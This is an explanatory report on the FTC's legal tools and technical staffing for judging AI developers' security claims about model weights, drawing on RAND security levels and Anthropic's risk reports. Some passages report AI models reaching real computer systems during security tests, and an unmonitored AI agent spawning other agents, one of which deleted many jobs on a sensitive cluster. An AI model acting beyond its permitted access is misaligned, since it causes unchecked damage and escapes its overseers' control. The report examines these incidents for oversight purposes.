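# Can the Federal Trade Commission Judge AI Companies' Security Claims? Its Technical Staff and Its Independence from the President

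## What does the FTC do when a company's security claim is in doubt?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that protects consumers and promotes competition across most of the economy. Part of its job is to police what companies say about themselves, including about their security. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them), now make public claims about how well they protect their systems, data and models. Few outsiders can check these claims, but the FTC has legal powers to try.

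The Commission has five seats. Commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party, according to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*. They decide by vote. Only two were serving in April 2026, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), and President Trump nominated another in November, according to Appel's *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner* (2026). Lawyers and economists work under the commissioners. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) lists a Bureau of Consumer Protection, a Bureau of Competition, an Office of Policy Planning, and a Bureau of Economics that supports the other three. The Bureau of Consumer Protection handles security claims, and its attorneys run the cases.

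### Deception, unfairness and substantiation

The FTC's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement still in use, the FTC (1983) defines a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to show that a customer actually believed the false claim.

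The Commission presumes that any express claim is material, reasoning that a business would not advertise something it thought customers didn't care about. It judges a claim aimed at specialists by what they know, so it reads a promise to corporate security buyers as a competent security buyer would. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. The Commission generally leaves puffery alone, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. That probably covers "We take security seriously," but it does not cover a specific claim such as "We encrypt every customer file."

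In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) calls a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This rule is called substantiation, and the FTC treats its statement on this rule as a companion to its statement on deception. The agency's lawyers can ask what evidence the company had on the day it made the claim and argue that the evidence was too weak. They don't have to show that the system was insecure, which may be very hard from outside. This helps an agency with limited technical knowledge, but someone at the FTC still has to know what a good security test looks like, because how much evidence is enough depends partly on what experts in the field would expect.

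### From first lead to consent order

The FTC's case against GoDaddy, one of the world's largest web hosting companies, shows how the agency usually proceeds. The case is one of more than 90 data security actions the FTC has brought.

FTC cases over security claims rarely start with a consumer's complaint. The FTC (2026) notes in a report to Congress on ransomware that people seldom know how a particular breach happened. Its staff often hear of breaches from the news or from the companies themselves, so the agency tends to learn about bad security after it has failed in public. That works tolerably well for stolen credit card numbers, which turn up on criminal markets, but it would work less well for theft by a foreign intelligence service, since the thief wants to keep it secret and the victim may not know it happened.

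Once staff have a lead, they can send a civil investigative demand, the only form of subpoena they may use in consumer protection cases. It can require documents, testimony and, unlike an ordinary subpoena, written answers to questions. A company that objects can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to order compliance. Investigations are normally confidential at this stage, but some become public. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents.

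Next, the staff compare what the company said with what it did. They assess whether its security measures were reasonable for a company that large and complex, taking into account how much consumer data it keeps, how sensitive the data are, and what better tools would have cost. The FTC does not demand perfect security, and a breach does not by itself prove a violation.

The FTC alleged that since 2018 GoDaddy had failed to keep an inventory of its machines and software updates, properly log and monitor security events, assess the risks to its shared hosting, or separate that hosting from less secure systems. Intruders got into customers' websites and data in several breaches between 2019 and 2022. Meanwhile, GoDaddy told customers, on its websites and in email and social media ads, that its security was reasonable. It also advertised "award-winning security", a phrase the FTC later singled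 out. The alleged failings were basic, and it doesn't take rare expertise to see that a hosting company should keep track of its servers.

The bureau then gave GoDaddy a draft complaint, and the two sides negotiated a settlement before the commissioners voted. In January 2025, they voted 5-0 to issue the complaint and accept the settlement, with one commissioner dissenting on a single count. To issue a complaint, which is an accusation, the commissioners must have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and that a case would serve the public interest.

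After that vote, the public has 30 days to comment. The Commission received only three comments on the GoDaddy order and made it final in May 2025, but comments can change an order. The privacy group EPIC says in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) that its comments led the FTC to tighten the data deletion terms it imposed on a school software company after a breach exposed the data of 10 million students.

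A company that contests the FTC's accusation goes before an administrative law judge, who holds a trial and issues an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, which then decides whether the company it voted to accuse broke the law. If the company loses there, it can appeal to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can instead go straight to a federal court and ask for an injunction. But security cases seldom get that far. The ransomware report describes a series of actions over breaches and attacks between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and the FTC settled all of them.

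A settlement can leave the FTC's technical allegations unproven. GoDaddy settled without admitting or denying the allegations against it. The "Findings" section of the FTC's *Decision and Order* only identifies the companies and states that the Commission has jurisdiction and that the proceeding is in the public interest. It does not establish that GoDaddy's monitoring was poor. Readers who want to know whether the agency got its technical facts right must rely on the complaint, which no judge tested.

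The settlement produces a consent order, which binds the company to stated duties for years. GoDaddy's order bars it from misrepresenting its security and gave it 90 days to set up a comprehensive security program. Staff must log in with a phishing-resistant method or an equally secure alternative. The company must also scan its networks for vulnerabilities every day and run a penetration test, in which testers try to break in, at least once a year.

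GoDaddy must also hire an independent assessor, approved by an FTC official, to report on its compliance. The first assessment covers one year and later ones cover two years each, for 20 years in all. Assessors may not rely mainly on management's assurances, and they must list the evidence they examined and the hours each team member worked. GoDaddy must send the first assessment to the FTC, but it keeps later ones on file and provides them on request. People disagree about how well assessors do this job in practice.

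The FTC may stop using 20 years as the standard length for its orders. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education* describes two proposed orders that expire after 10 years. In June 2026, Swift and Vasant (2026) reported in *US FTC chairman may revamp 20-year antitrust, consumer protection orders* that Chairman Andrew Ferguson had told staff to examine whether the 20-year default, a policy from 1995, still makes sense.

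### What a false claim costs

A company that violates Section 5 for the first time usually pays no fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties when an advertiser breaks an FTC rule or an existing consent order, but normally not for deception alone, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744*. The camera company Verkada paid a $2.95 million penalty in 2024 after a hacker reached more than 150,000 of its customers' live cameras, but the FTC had also accused it of sending marketing email that violated the anti-spam law, which carries its own penalties.

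A company faces financial penalties once it breaches a consent order. A federal court sets the amount, up to $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The maximum did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had left the White House budget office without the inflation data it needed, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A single $53,088 penalty is trivial for a frontier developer, but the total can grow because the statute counts each day of a continuing failure to comply as a separate violation.

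It has become harder for the FTC to win refunds for consumers. For forty years the agency got the overwhelming majority of its consumer redress in fraud cases through Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorize the agency to obtain money for consumers over Section 5 violations. In its April 2026 testimony, the FTC called the ruling correct and asked Congress to change the law.

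The FTC still has a slower way to seek redress. It can win an administrative order, wait for every appeal to finish, and then sue. In that suit, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can also agree to pay as part of a settlement. In December 2025, Illusory Systems accepted a proposed order that would require it to return the money it had recovered after hackers stole $186 million from its customers.

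A first offender mostly faces supervision and the embarrassment of a public complaint. For a frontier developer, the embarrassment might well do more harm than the supervision, at least if customers and governments think the FTC understands the security claims it is judging.

### Model weights

The most important security claim in frontier AI concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, which is slow and very expensive. The result is, in effect, a large set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it.

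A developer can monitor how customers use its model, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, and it can't remotely disable that copy. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it to remove the refusals the developer built in.

For these reasons, frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe, among other things, how they guard their weights. What a promise to guard the weights means depends heavily on who the attacker is. Keeping out a state-level attacker, meaning a government intelligence or military service or a group with comparable resources, is far harder than keeping out ordinary criminals. A developer could honestly claim that it can keep out criminals but have no reasonable basis for claiming that it can keep out a state-level attacker.

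The FTC frames its reasonableness standard around consumers' personal data, which does not include model weights. The agency has already gone beyond personal data. Its GoDaddy order protects the hosting service as well as the information on it, and its Illusory case concerned stolen money. But in both cases, customers bore the harm directly. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer's subscribers might notice nothing, and the injury would fall on the public if somebody later misused the copy. That makes unfairness difficult to argue. Deception looks more promising because it depends on what the developer promised, and a business that chose a developer for its security has clearly relied on such a promise. The case is weaker when the promise is a sentence in a safety framework that no customer reads before buying. The presumption that express claims are material would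 help the FTC there, but a developer could contest it.

### What a credible judgment would need

If the FTC investigates such a claim, it may announce that the claim was false or close the case without charges. Whether people should believe either result depends on the agency's competence and impartiality.

Competence means that the agency can find out whether the claim is true. This takes both the legal power to demand documents and people who know which documents to ask for, notice what is missing from them, and recognize a weak defence even when the company's engineers describe it as strong. The staff do most of this analysis before any commissioner votes.

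Impartiality means that the agency decides on the evidence, and that others have reason to believe it does. Favouritism would be most obvious in the commissioners' votes, but a chairman who steers staff toward one company and away from another could do the same damage earlier and less visibly. An agency can also be technically competent without being impartial, since commissioners could drop a case as a favour however good their engineers are. Even impartial commissioners can be wrong if their staff misread the system. Since most security cases end in settlements that no court examines, outsiders usually cannot check the agency's conclusions. They need reason to trust the officials who reached them, and a fair decision does not provide that if nobody has reason to think the officials are fair.

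## What would the agency need to know to judge an AI developer's security claim?

How much expertise the FTC needs depends on what the developer said. In a control claim, the developer says that a particular control exists, such as "Two people must approve any access to our weights". In a process claim, it says that a particular action took place, such as "An outside firm tested our defences". In a protection claim, it predicts that its defences would hold against certain attackers, such as "Our weights are secure against organized criminals". FTC lawyers can settle most control and process claims with documents and sworn testimony, as they would in any other case. To judge a protection claim, the agency must assess what attackers can do, and nobody has fully observed the most capable ones.

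### Controls and processes

Some claims need almost no technical skill to check. In its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, Anthropic said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the 5–10% range its own standard anticipated. An investigator with the payroll and a definition of "security-adjacent" could verify that figure.

A claim about a security control is harder to judge when it implies that the control applies in every case. For example, "two people must approve access" is false if one administrator can skip the step. In the same report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work. An FTC lawyer can understand a list of exceptions, but somebody has to think to ask for it first.

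A control can also exist and fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into real computer systems during security tests, because an outside firm's test environment had a misconfigured connection to the internet. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but didn't begin reviewing them until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These incidents didn't involve stolen weights, but they show why an investigator should ask both whether a company keeps logs and who reads them.

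Sometimes the company has not logged the relevant events. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk disclosures, describes a setting that switched off the filters against biological misuse for contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026 and stopped the system from recording what those filters would have flagged. A lawyer who demanded the log of flagged conversations for that traffic would have received an empty one and might have found it reassuring, while a technologist would more likely have wondered how 133 million exchanges had produced no flags.

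The FTC can check claims about process against contracts, invoices and reports, and the people who did the work can testify. The adjectives in a claim are usually harder to check. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) marks a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" as completed on October 6. Red-teaming means attacking one's own defences to find weaknesses. "World-class" is probably puffery. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, describes the aim more exactly, saying that the company's own team should be better at finding ways around its models' misuse safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. If Anthropic kept the results, the FTC could check whether the team met that aim.

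Anthropic also promises in that policy to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures and will not focus on "substantive outcomes". A clean review would therefore be good evidence that Anthropic followed those procedures, but weak evidence that its model weights are safe.

### RAND's five security levels

The AI industry usually ranks attackers using the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). For each level, the report describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop and lists measures that would probably be the minimum for stopping them.

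| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; elite outside testers; two independent layers of security |
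| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage for weights; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use; eight independent layers |

RAND built the scale mainly from expert opinion. Its researchers interviewed 32 specialists, including six government national security staff and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. A defence first appears on the scale at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. Many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of their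 views.

The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers and about what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed on basic questions about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. More data would help, but little is available. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates of the danger based on public cases will be too low.

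RAND also defines its highest level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 through SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. It also warned that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so the FTC could not conclude that a developer had failed a level just by counting missing measures.

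Others have since tried to write something closer to a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the SL5 Task Force, which has more than 50 participants from AI labs, chip suppliers, data centres and national security. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the original framework to research know-how, which is harder to guard because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

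An agreed standard would make the FTC's job easier. A developer that said "we meet the SL5 standard" would turn one protection claim into a long list of control claims, which investigators could check one by one. But the FTC would have to rely on whoever wrote the standard to determine whether a system that passes every item would really stop a state-level attacker.

### Where developers stand

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes a security program meant to protect its ASL-3 weights against "most non-state attackers", such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The program's scope excludes state programs that specifically target the company, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic concedes that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

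The August report keeps those exclusions. By the security blogger's account, Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the nation-state standard. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the company's candour but calls the exclusion "No good", because the theft of its newest model would be extremely bad. An outside commentator's estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, which fits what Anthropic says about itself, but the FTC could not treat that estimate as an audit.

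Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry than it commits to itself. In the July 2026 version of its policy, it says that a model able to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons would likely call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It says it cannot commit to following that recommendation unilaterally, and it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for such a model. RAND's benchmark for the higher level, SL5, requires isolated networks, and Anthropic (2026) wrote in its published security goals that it was sceptical such networks would be feasible within one to two years.

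The FTC can hardly accuse a company of deceiving customers about state-level attackers when the company has said publicly that it can't stop them. But it would have a case against a developer that promised more protection, or whose sales staff did.

### The evidence behind an upper-level claim

If a developer announced that its weights were secure at SL4 or above, the FTC would want to see an architecture review, in which engineers trace every route by which the weights could leave the company. The review has to be complete, because strong security in one place doesn't make up for weak security in another. RAND gives the example of a well-defended system with a second, less secure copy of the weights somewhere else. At SL4, RAND also stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so the reviewers need to understand chips and data centres as well as code.

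Access logs record who reached the weights and when. Their value depends on whether an intruder could have altered them, which is presumably why RAND calls for hardware protection of the logs at SL4. Missing records matter as much as altered ones. According to the August report, Anthropic did not monitor the AI use of an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it because it has no record to check, and an FTC investigator would have none either.

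A red team's failure to break in is reassuring only to the extent that the team resembled the attacker. Even for SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. For SL4, it calls for repeated attempts to get the weights out, and for people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. A state intelligence service may spend years on a target, so two weeks of testing from outside the network would show very little about whether the developer could keep one out. A lawyer might notice only that the testers failed to get in, and miss the narrow scope that someone who has run such tests would see on the first page of the report.

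The developer would also have to show how it handles its people and suppliers. RAND's upper security levels include integrity tests for employees, vetting of investors and, at SL5, supervised access for everyone. Hardware and software at SL5 should come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. The FTC can easily collect personnel policies and supply contracts, but deciding whether a chip supplier is trustworthy is closer to counterintelligence than to consumer protection.

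The hardest evidence to get is classified information about what attacks particular governments can carry out. Only people with security clearances could read it, and the FTC could not quote it in a public complaint. The developer may never have seen it either, in which case its engineers have had to guess what the attackers they claim to stop are capable of.

### One commitment taken apart

In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". Its May 2025 and February 2026 reports describe those protections in detail, including ten named security controls. Together, the policy and reports contain at least four statements that the FTC could test.

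| Statement | What the FTC would request | Who could read it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second employee approves each request for access to the weights | Access rules, system settings, approval logs, the list of exceptions | A lawyer for the rules; a cloud security engineer for the settings and logs | Whether some route to the weights avoids the approval system |
| Outside experts regularly attack Anthropic's systems to test them | Contracts, instructions to the testers, their reports, records of repairs | A lawyer for the dates and payments; an experienced tester for the difficulty of the test | What a richer or more patient team would have found |
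| The program protects the weights against most non-state attackers | Threat assessments, system designs, test results, incident files, internal email | Someone who has attacked or defended comparable systems | Whether a skilled criminal group would fail, and whether a theft has already gone unnoticed |
| The protections stay as strong or get stronger | Dated lists of controls and exceptions, unredacted risk reports | An engineer who can compare the versions | Whether attackers improved faster than the defences |

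The approval rule is the easiest to test. As Anthropic described it in 2025, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission then expires. An FTC data scientist could take a year of approval logs, count how many requests the second person refused and measure how long each decision took. If approvers granted nearly everything within seconds, the rule would do little to protect the weights.

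The FTC has an advantage over outside researchers because it could use a civil investigative demand to obtain what Anthropic redacts. In February, Anthropic redacted part of its description of the approval rule. In August, according to the security blogger, it redacted caveats on six of its ten controls without saying which six. An investigator would need those caveats to judge the controls. Within the company, Anthropic's policy is to share the final unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and the unredacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out its security goals, goes to all full-time staff.

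Anthropic's protection claim excludes "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defines as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. That seems to include the employees who use the approval system. If one of them stole the weights, the company could correctly say that it had never claimed to stop such a person. Until May 2025, according to Anthropic's published version history (2026), the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An investigator who tested the current claim against that older definition would get the wrong answer.

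No document could show that a criminal group would fail, but past incidents help a little. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including one of its most capable, outside their assigned work. The path stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip reached the company. Nobody took any weights, and using a model is much easier than stealing one. But an investigator would want to know why the company needed the tip, and whether it would also have needed one to discover a theft of the weights.

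"Maintain or improve" is ambiguous. Anthropic promises measures that are "equally or more robust", but it could keep all ten controls unchanged while the weights become easier to steal because attackers get better. By the blogger's account, the August report warns of a similar risk, saying that Anthropic expects models' capabilities to improve faster than defences and its own exposure to grow as it adds computing sites. Before any engineer could test the promise, the FTC would have to decide whether a reasonable customer would take it to mean that the controls will stay as strong as they are now or that the weights will stay as hard to steal.

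Anthropic has also made comparisons over time harder. Earlier versions of its policy defined ASL-3 partly through a list of required controls, which the company dropped as "overly rigid". The list gave outsiders specific controls to check, while its replacement is largely an argument that the protections are good enough. Security professionals do have good reasons to dislike fixed lists, and RAND warns that they can distract an organization from its particular needs.

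### Can the FTC just ask what evidence the company had?

The best counterargument is that the FTC doesn't have to measure a developer's security. Under the substantiation rule, it can ask for the developer's evidence and review it without testing the system. If that is right, judging a protection claim takes little more expertise than judging the other two kinds.

The reply works well when the developer has little evidence. Suppose a developer tells a bank that its model weights are safe from foreign intelligence services, but its file contains only a certificate for ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, and the report of a two-week penetration test. The FTC could challenge the claim without trying to break into the developer's systems. It could point out that Anthropic holds the same certificate and still says it can't stop nation-state attackers, and ask what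 this developer had that Anthropic lacked. One competent expert could explain why the two documents don't support the claim.

If a company's head of security wrote in an email that a security claim was untrue and the marketing department published it anyway, the FTC's lawyers need no technical help to understand the email. A developer that advertises "independent tests show" must also have those tests, and the results must match what it says about them.

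A security claim is harder to judge when the developer has a lot of evidence for it. Suppose the developer has a detailed assessment of likely attackers, three red-team reports from a respected firm and a signed opinion from a former intelligence official who considers the defences sufficient. The FTC would have to decide whether that evidence was enough. Under its substantiation policy, it weighs, among other things, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting better evidence and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. The harm from stolen weights could be enormous, which is a reason to require a lot of evidence. But experts don't agree on how much that should be at SL4 and SL5. Some of RAND's own interviewees thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, so a developer could find a qualified person to say so and rely on that opinion in good faith.

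The FTC could respond with its own expert, but its staff would still have to choose that expert and understand the disagreement. They would also have to find the flaws in the red-team reports. For example, the company may have told the testers to stay away from the servers that hold the weights, or ended each exercise as soon as its monitors caught them. Such limits may appear in one line of an appendix, or only in the instructions given to the testers. Staff who don't know what a serious test includes would not notice that something was left out.

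A developer can have good evidence for a security claim that turns out to be false, because an attacker knew of a weakness that nobody else had found. If the FTC correctly found the evidence adequate and closed the case, customers might well conclude that the company's model weights were safe, when the agency had established only that the company had reason to believe they were. The substantiation rule lets an agency with few technologists catch careless boasts, but it helps much less with a carefully worded claim backed by hundreds of pages of technical evidence, which a frontier developer with a large security team and good lawyers is likely to produce.

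## How many technologists does the FTC have, and what do they do?

The FTC, which enforces more than 80 laws, does not publish how many technologists it currently has. In early 2023 it had about a dozen, meaning staff hired for technical skill rather than as lawyers or economists, and it planned to hire about a dozen more. Since then it has dismissed some of its technologists and changed its technology chief twice, and about 250 people left the agency in a single year. Some technologists were still there in October 2025. A reasonable guess for today is between a handful and two dozen.

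### From a mobile unit to an Office of Technology

The FTC used to rely on other agencies for most of its technical knowledge. In the 1930s, when it policed radio ads for magnetic heating pads and instant bunion cures, its staff asked the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service for scientific opinions, according to a 2023 post on the FTC's website by Stephanie Nguyen, then its chief technologist.

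The FTC hired its first chief technologist around 2010, during the Obama administration, to advise on emerging technology, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). In 2012, the Bureau of Consumer Protection set up a Mobile Technology Unit. In 2015, the FTC replaced it with an Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which covered more subjects, including data security, connected cars and algorithms, according to Hunton's *FTC Forms Office of Technology Research and Investigation*.

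The research office did some real security work. Samuel Levine, then head of the bureau, describes two of its experiments in the FTC's *Looking back*. In one, the staff posted realistic but fake consumer data on a website where people share text anonymously, and fraudsters tried to use it within nine minutes. In the other, the staff found 50 shopping sites with a flaw that let criminals copy customers' details at checkout, and tried to make purchases there with planted details. The purchases failed, but fraudsters used the details many months later. Both experiments were clever and cheap, but they worked because the criminals revealed the theft by using the stolen details. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of model weights could avoid giving itself away like this.

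None of this gave the agency stable technical leadership. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020) lists the chief technologist post as vacant. Nguyen, whose background was in designing and building digital products, became acting chief technologist in October 2021, and the FTC later made her appointment permanent.

In February 2023, the commissioners voted 4-0 to create the Office of Technology, with Nguyen in charge. Its job was to support investigations, advise staff and commissioners on policy, and follow new technology through workshops and research. Nguyen put investigations first. She argued that the agency could no longer rely solely on finding experts one case at a time, because too many cases needed them.

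Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* reports that Nguyen expected to hire about 12 people, roughly doubling the number of technologists. The estimate of about a dozen before the expansion comes from that article. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, told the magazine that critics had sometimes faulted the FTC for not fully understanding the technology it policed. He thought in-house experts would make the agency less dependent on explanations from the companies it investigated. The same worry applies to a frontier developer, which will usually know far more about its own defences than anyone else does.

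### What technologists do in a case

In March 2024, the office's staff published a report on building technical capacity in law enforcement agencies, based on what they learned from setting up their own office. After leaving the FTC, Nguyen wrote *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide for state agencies, with three other former government technologists. Georgetown Law publishes it as a template that follows a case from the first lead to the settlement. The guide concerns enforcement agencies in general, but the tasks it describes match those the FTC gave its own office, and each would apply to a claim about model weights.

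Before an investigation opens, technologists read the company's public documents and judge whether its claims are technically plausible. They also advise the lawyers on what kinds of experts the case is likely to need. For example, a claim that no single employee can access a model's weights might require someone who has administered large cloud systems.

Technologists then help draft the civil investigative demand. If the FTC asked for "all documents about the security of model weights", the developer's lawyers could argue for weeks about what the phrase means, or send thousands of pages of policies. A technologist would ask for the permission settings on particular storage systems, the approval logs for a stated year, and every exception the company had granted. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who advised the Justice Department and helped write the guide, makes a similar point in the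 podcast interview *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (Sherman, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). She says much of her work with regulators is finding the right jargon, because a request in the wrong words may not produce the documents they want.

Companies sometimes offer investigators a sample of their data and say the full set would be too much trouble to produce. Erie Meyer, a technologist at the FTC under two administrations, says in the interview that offices with a technologist learned to refuse, with the motto "sampling is for ice cream". Accepting a sample would be particularly dangerous in a weights case. If a developer approved 10,000 requests properly and one administrator bypassed the system twice, a sample of 200 requests would almost certainly miss both bypasses.

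Meyer also describes a case at an agency she doesn't name. The fine depended partly on how many people had seen a certain web page, and the attorneys were sure that not even the company could know. She opened the developer tools in an ordinary browser and showed them the code that counted visitors. Anyone who had built a website would have thought to do this.

Once the company has produced its evidence, technologists read the source code, system diagrams and database designs, look for gaps, and consult outside specialists. They also help lawyers question engineers under oath. For example, an engineer might testify that all access to the weights goes through one approval service. A technologist sitting beside the lawyer could point out a backup system on the company's diagram that appears to bypass the service, and the lawyer could ask about it right away. Without the technologist, the FTC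 might notice the backup system months later or not at all.

Technologists also test products. The Bureau of Consumer Protection has a Tech Lab whose computers and network are physically separate from the agency's main network, so that staff can use technology as consumers do. In a privacy assessment it reviewed in January 2026, the FTC describes tools for capturing websites, app code, network traffic and the flow of data between devices. Lab users examine content that is open to the public, free or for a fee. That suits a case like the one against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put the figure at 53%. Anyone can feed text to a detector and count the mistakes. The lab's equipment would help less in checking how a frontier developer protects its model weights. The systems that store them are closed to the public by design, so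 FTC staff would depend on documents, testimony and whatever access the company granted.

If the case reaches a settlement, technologists turn vague aims into specific duties and work out how to check compliance. In her 2023 post, Nguyen gave an example of her team's work, the requirement for phishing-resistant login in the FTC's case against the alcohol delivery company Drizly. The GoDaddy order contains much the same requirement.

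This is a lot of work for a few people, and most of it falls early in a case. Nguyen and colleagues want technologists to attend the case team's regular meetings because it is much harder for them to help when the lawyers call them in late. An expert who joins just before trial can explain the evidence but can't get a log that the company has since deleted.

### Departures since January 2025

In early 2025, the FTC dismissed around a dozen people from four offices, including the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff*, so only some of them can have been technologists. But the wider federal cuts at the time began with probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, and a two-year-old office probably had a higher-than-average proportion of them.

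Three people led the FTC's technologists in 2025. Jake Denton replaced Nguyen in February. He had graduated from university in 2021 and worked as a technology policy researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. By December, the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) showed Ian Mason as acting head of the Office of Technology, and the office's web page also lists him as acting chief technology officer. Neither Denton's policy research nor Nguyen's product design is a background in defending computer systems. That may not matter if their staff have such a background, but the head of a small office has a large say in whom it hires.

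The best public evidence that the office survived is Meyer's statement in October 2025 that the FTC still had a team of technologists, including a number from the Biden years. She did not say how many there were, and the office's web page does not either. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* and *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* list the office among the agency's support units but do not show its staff or budget separately. Some technologists have also worked inside the bureaus, so even an exact count for the office might miss a few.

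There are better figures for the whole agency. They come from the FTC's table of past budgets and staff, its two budget requests, and its acting inspector general's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (Gould 2026). Fiscal years run from October to September, and the staff numbers are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

| Fiscal year | Budget from Congress | Staff |
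|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $430 million | 1,217 |
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225, with about 250 departures during the year |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | No final figure; the FTC asked for 1,100 |
| 2027 (request) | $426.7 million | 1,183 |

The drop from 1,292 to 1,225 understates the losses, because someone who left halfway through the year still counts as half an employee. Gould says the 250 departures were nearly double the usual number and many were from critical roles. The FTC had offered staff incentives to leave because it expected a smaller budget. It had nearly 1,300 employees in January 2025 and hired only three attorneys between then and the end of September, so it probably finished the fiscal year with closer to 1,100 employees.

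Chairman Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that 1,100 people would be enough for the agency to carry out its mission. Godoy reported for Reuters that this would be the FTC's smallest staff in ten years. A year later, Ferguson asked to restore the staff to 1,183 in the agency's 2027 request, which would add about $43 million to its 2026 budget.

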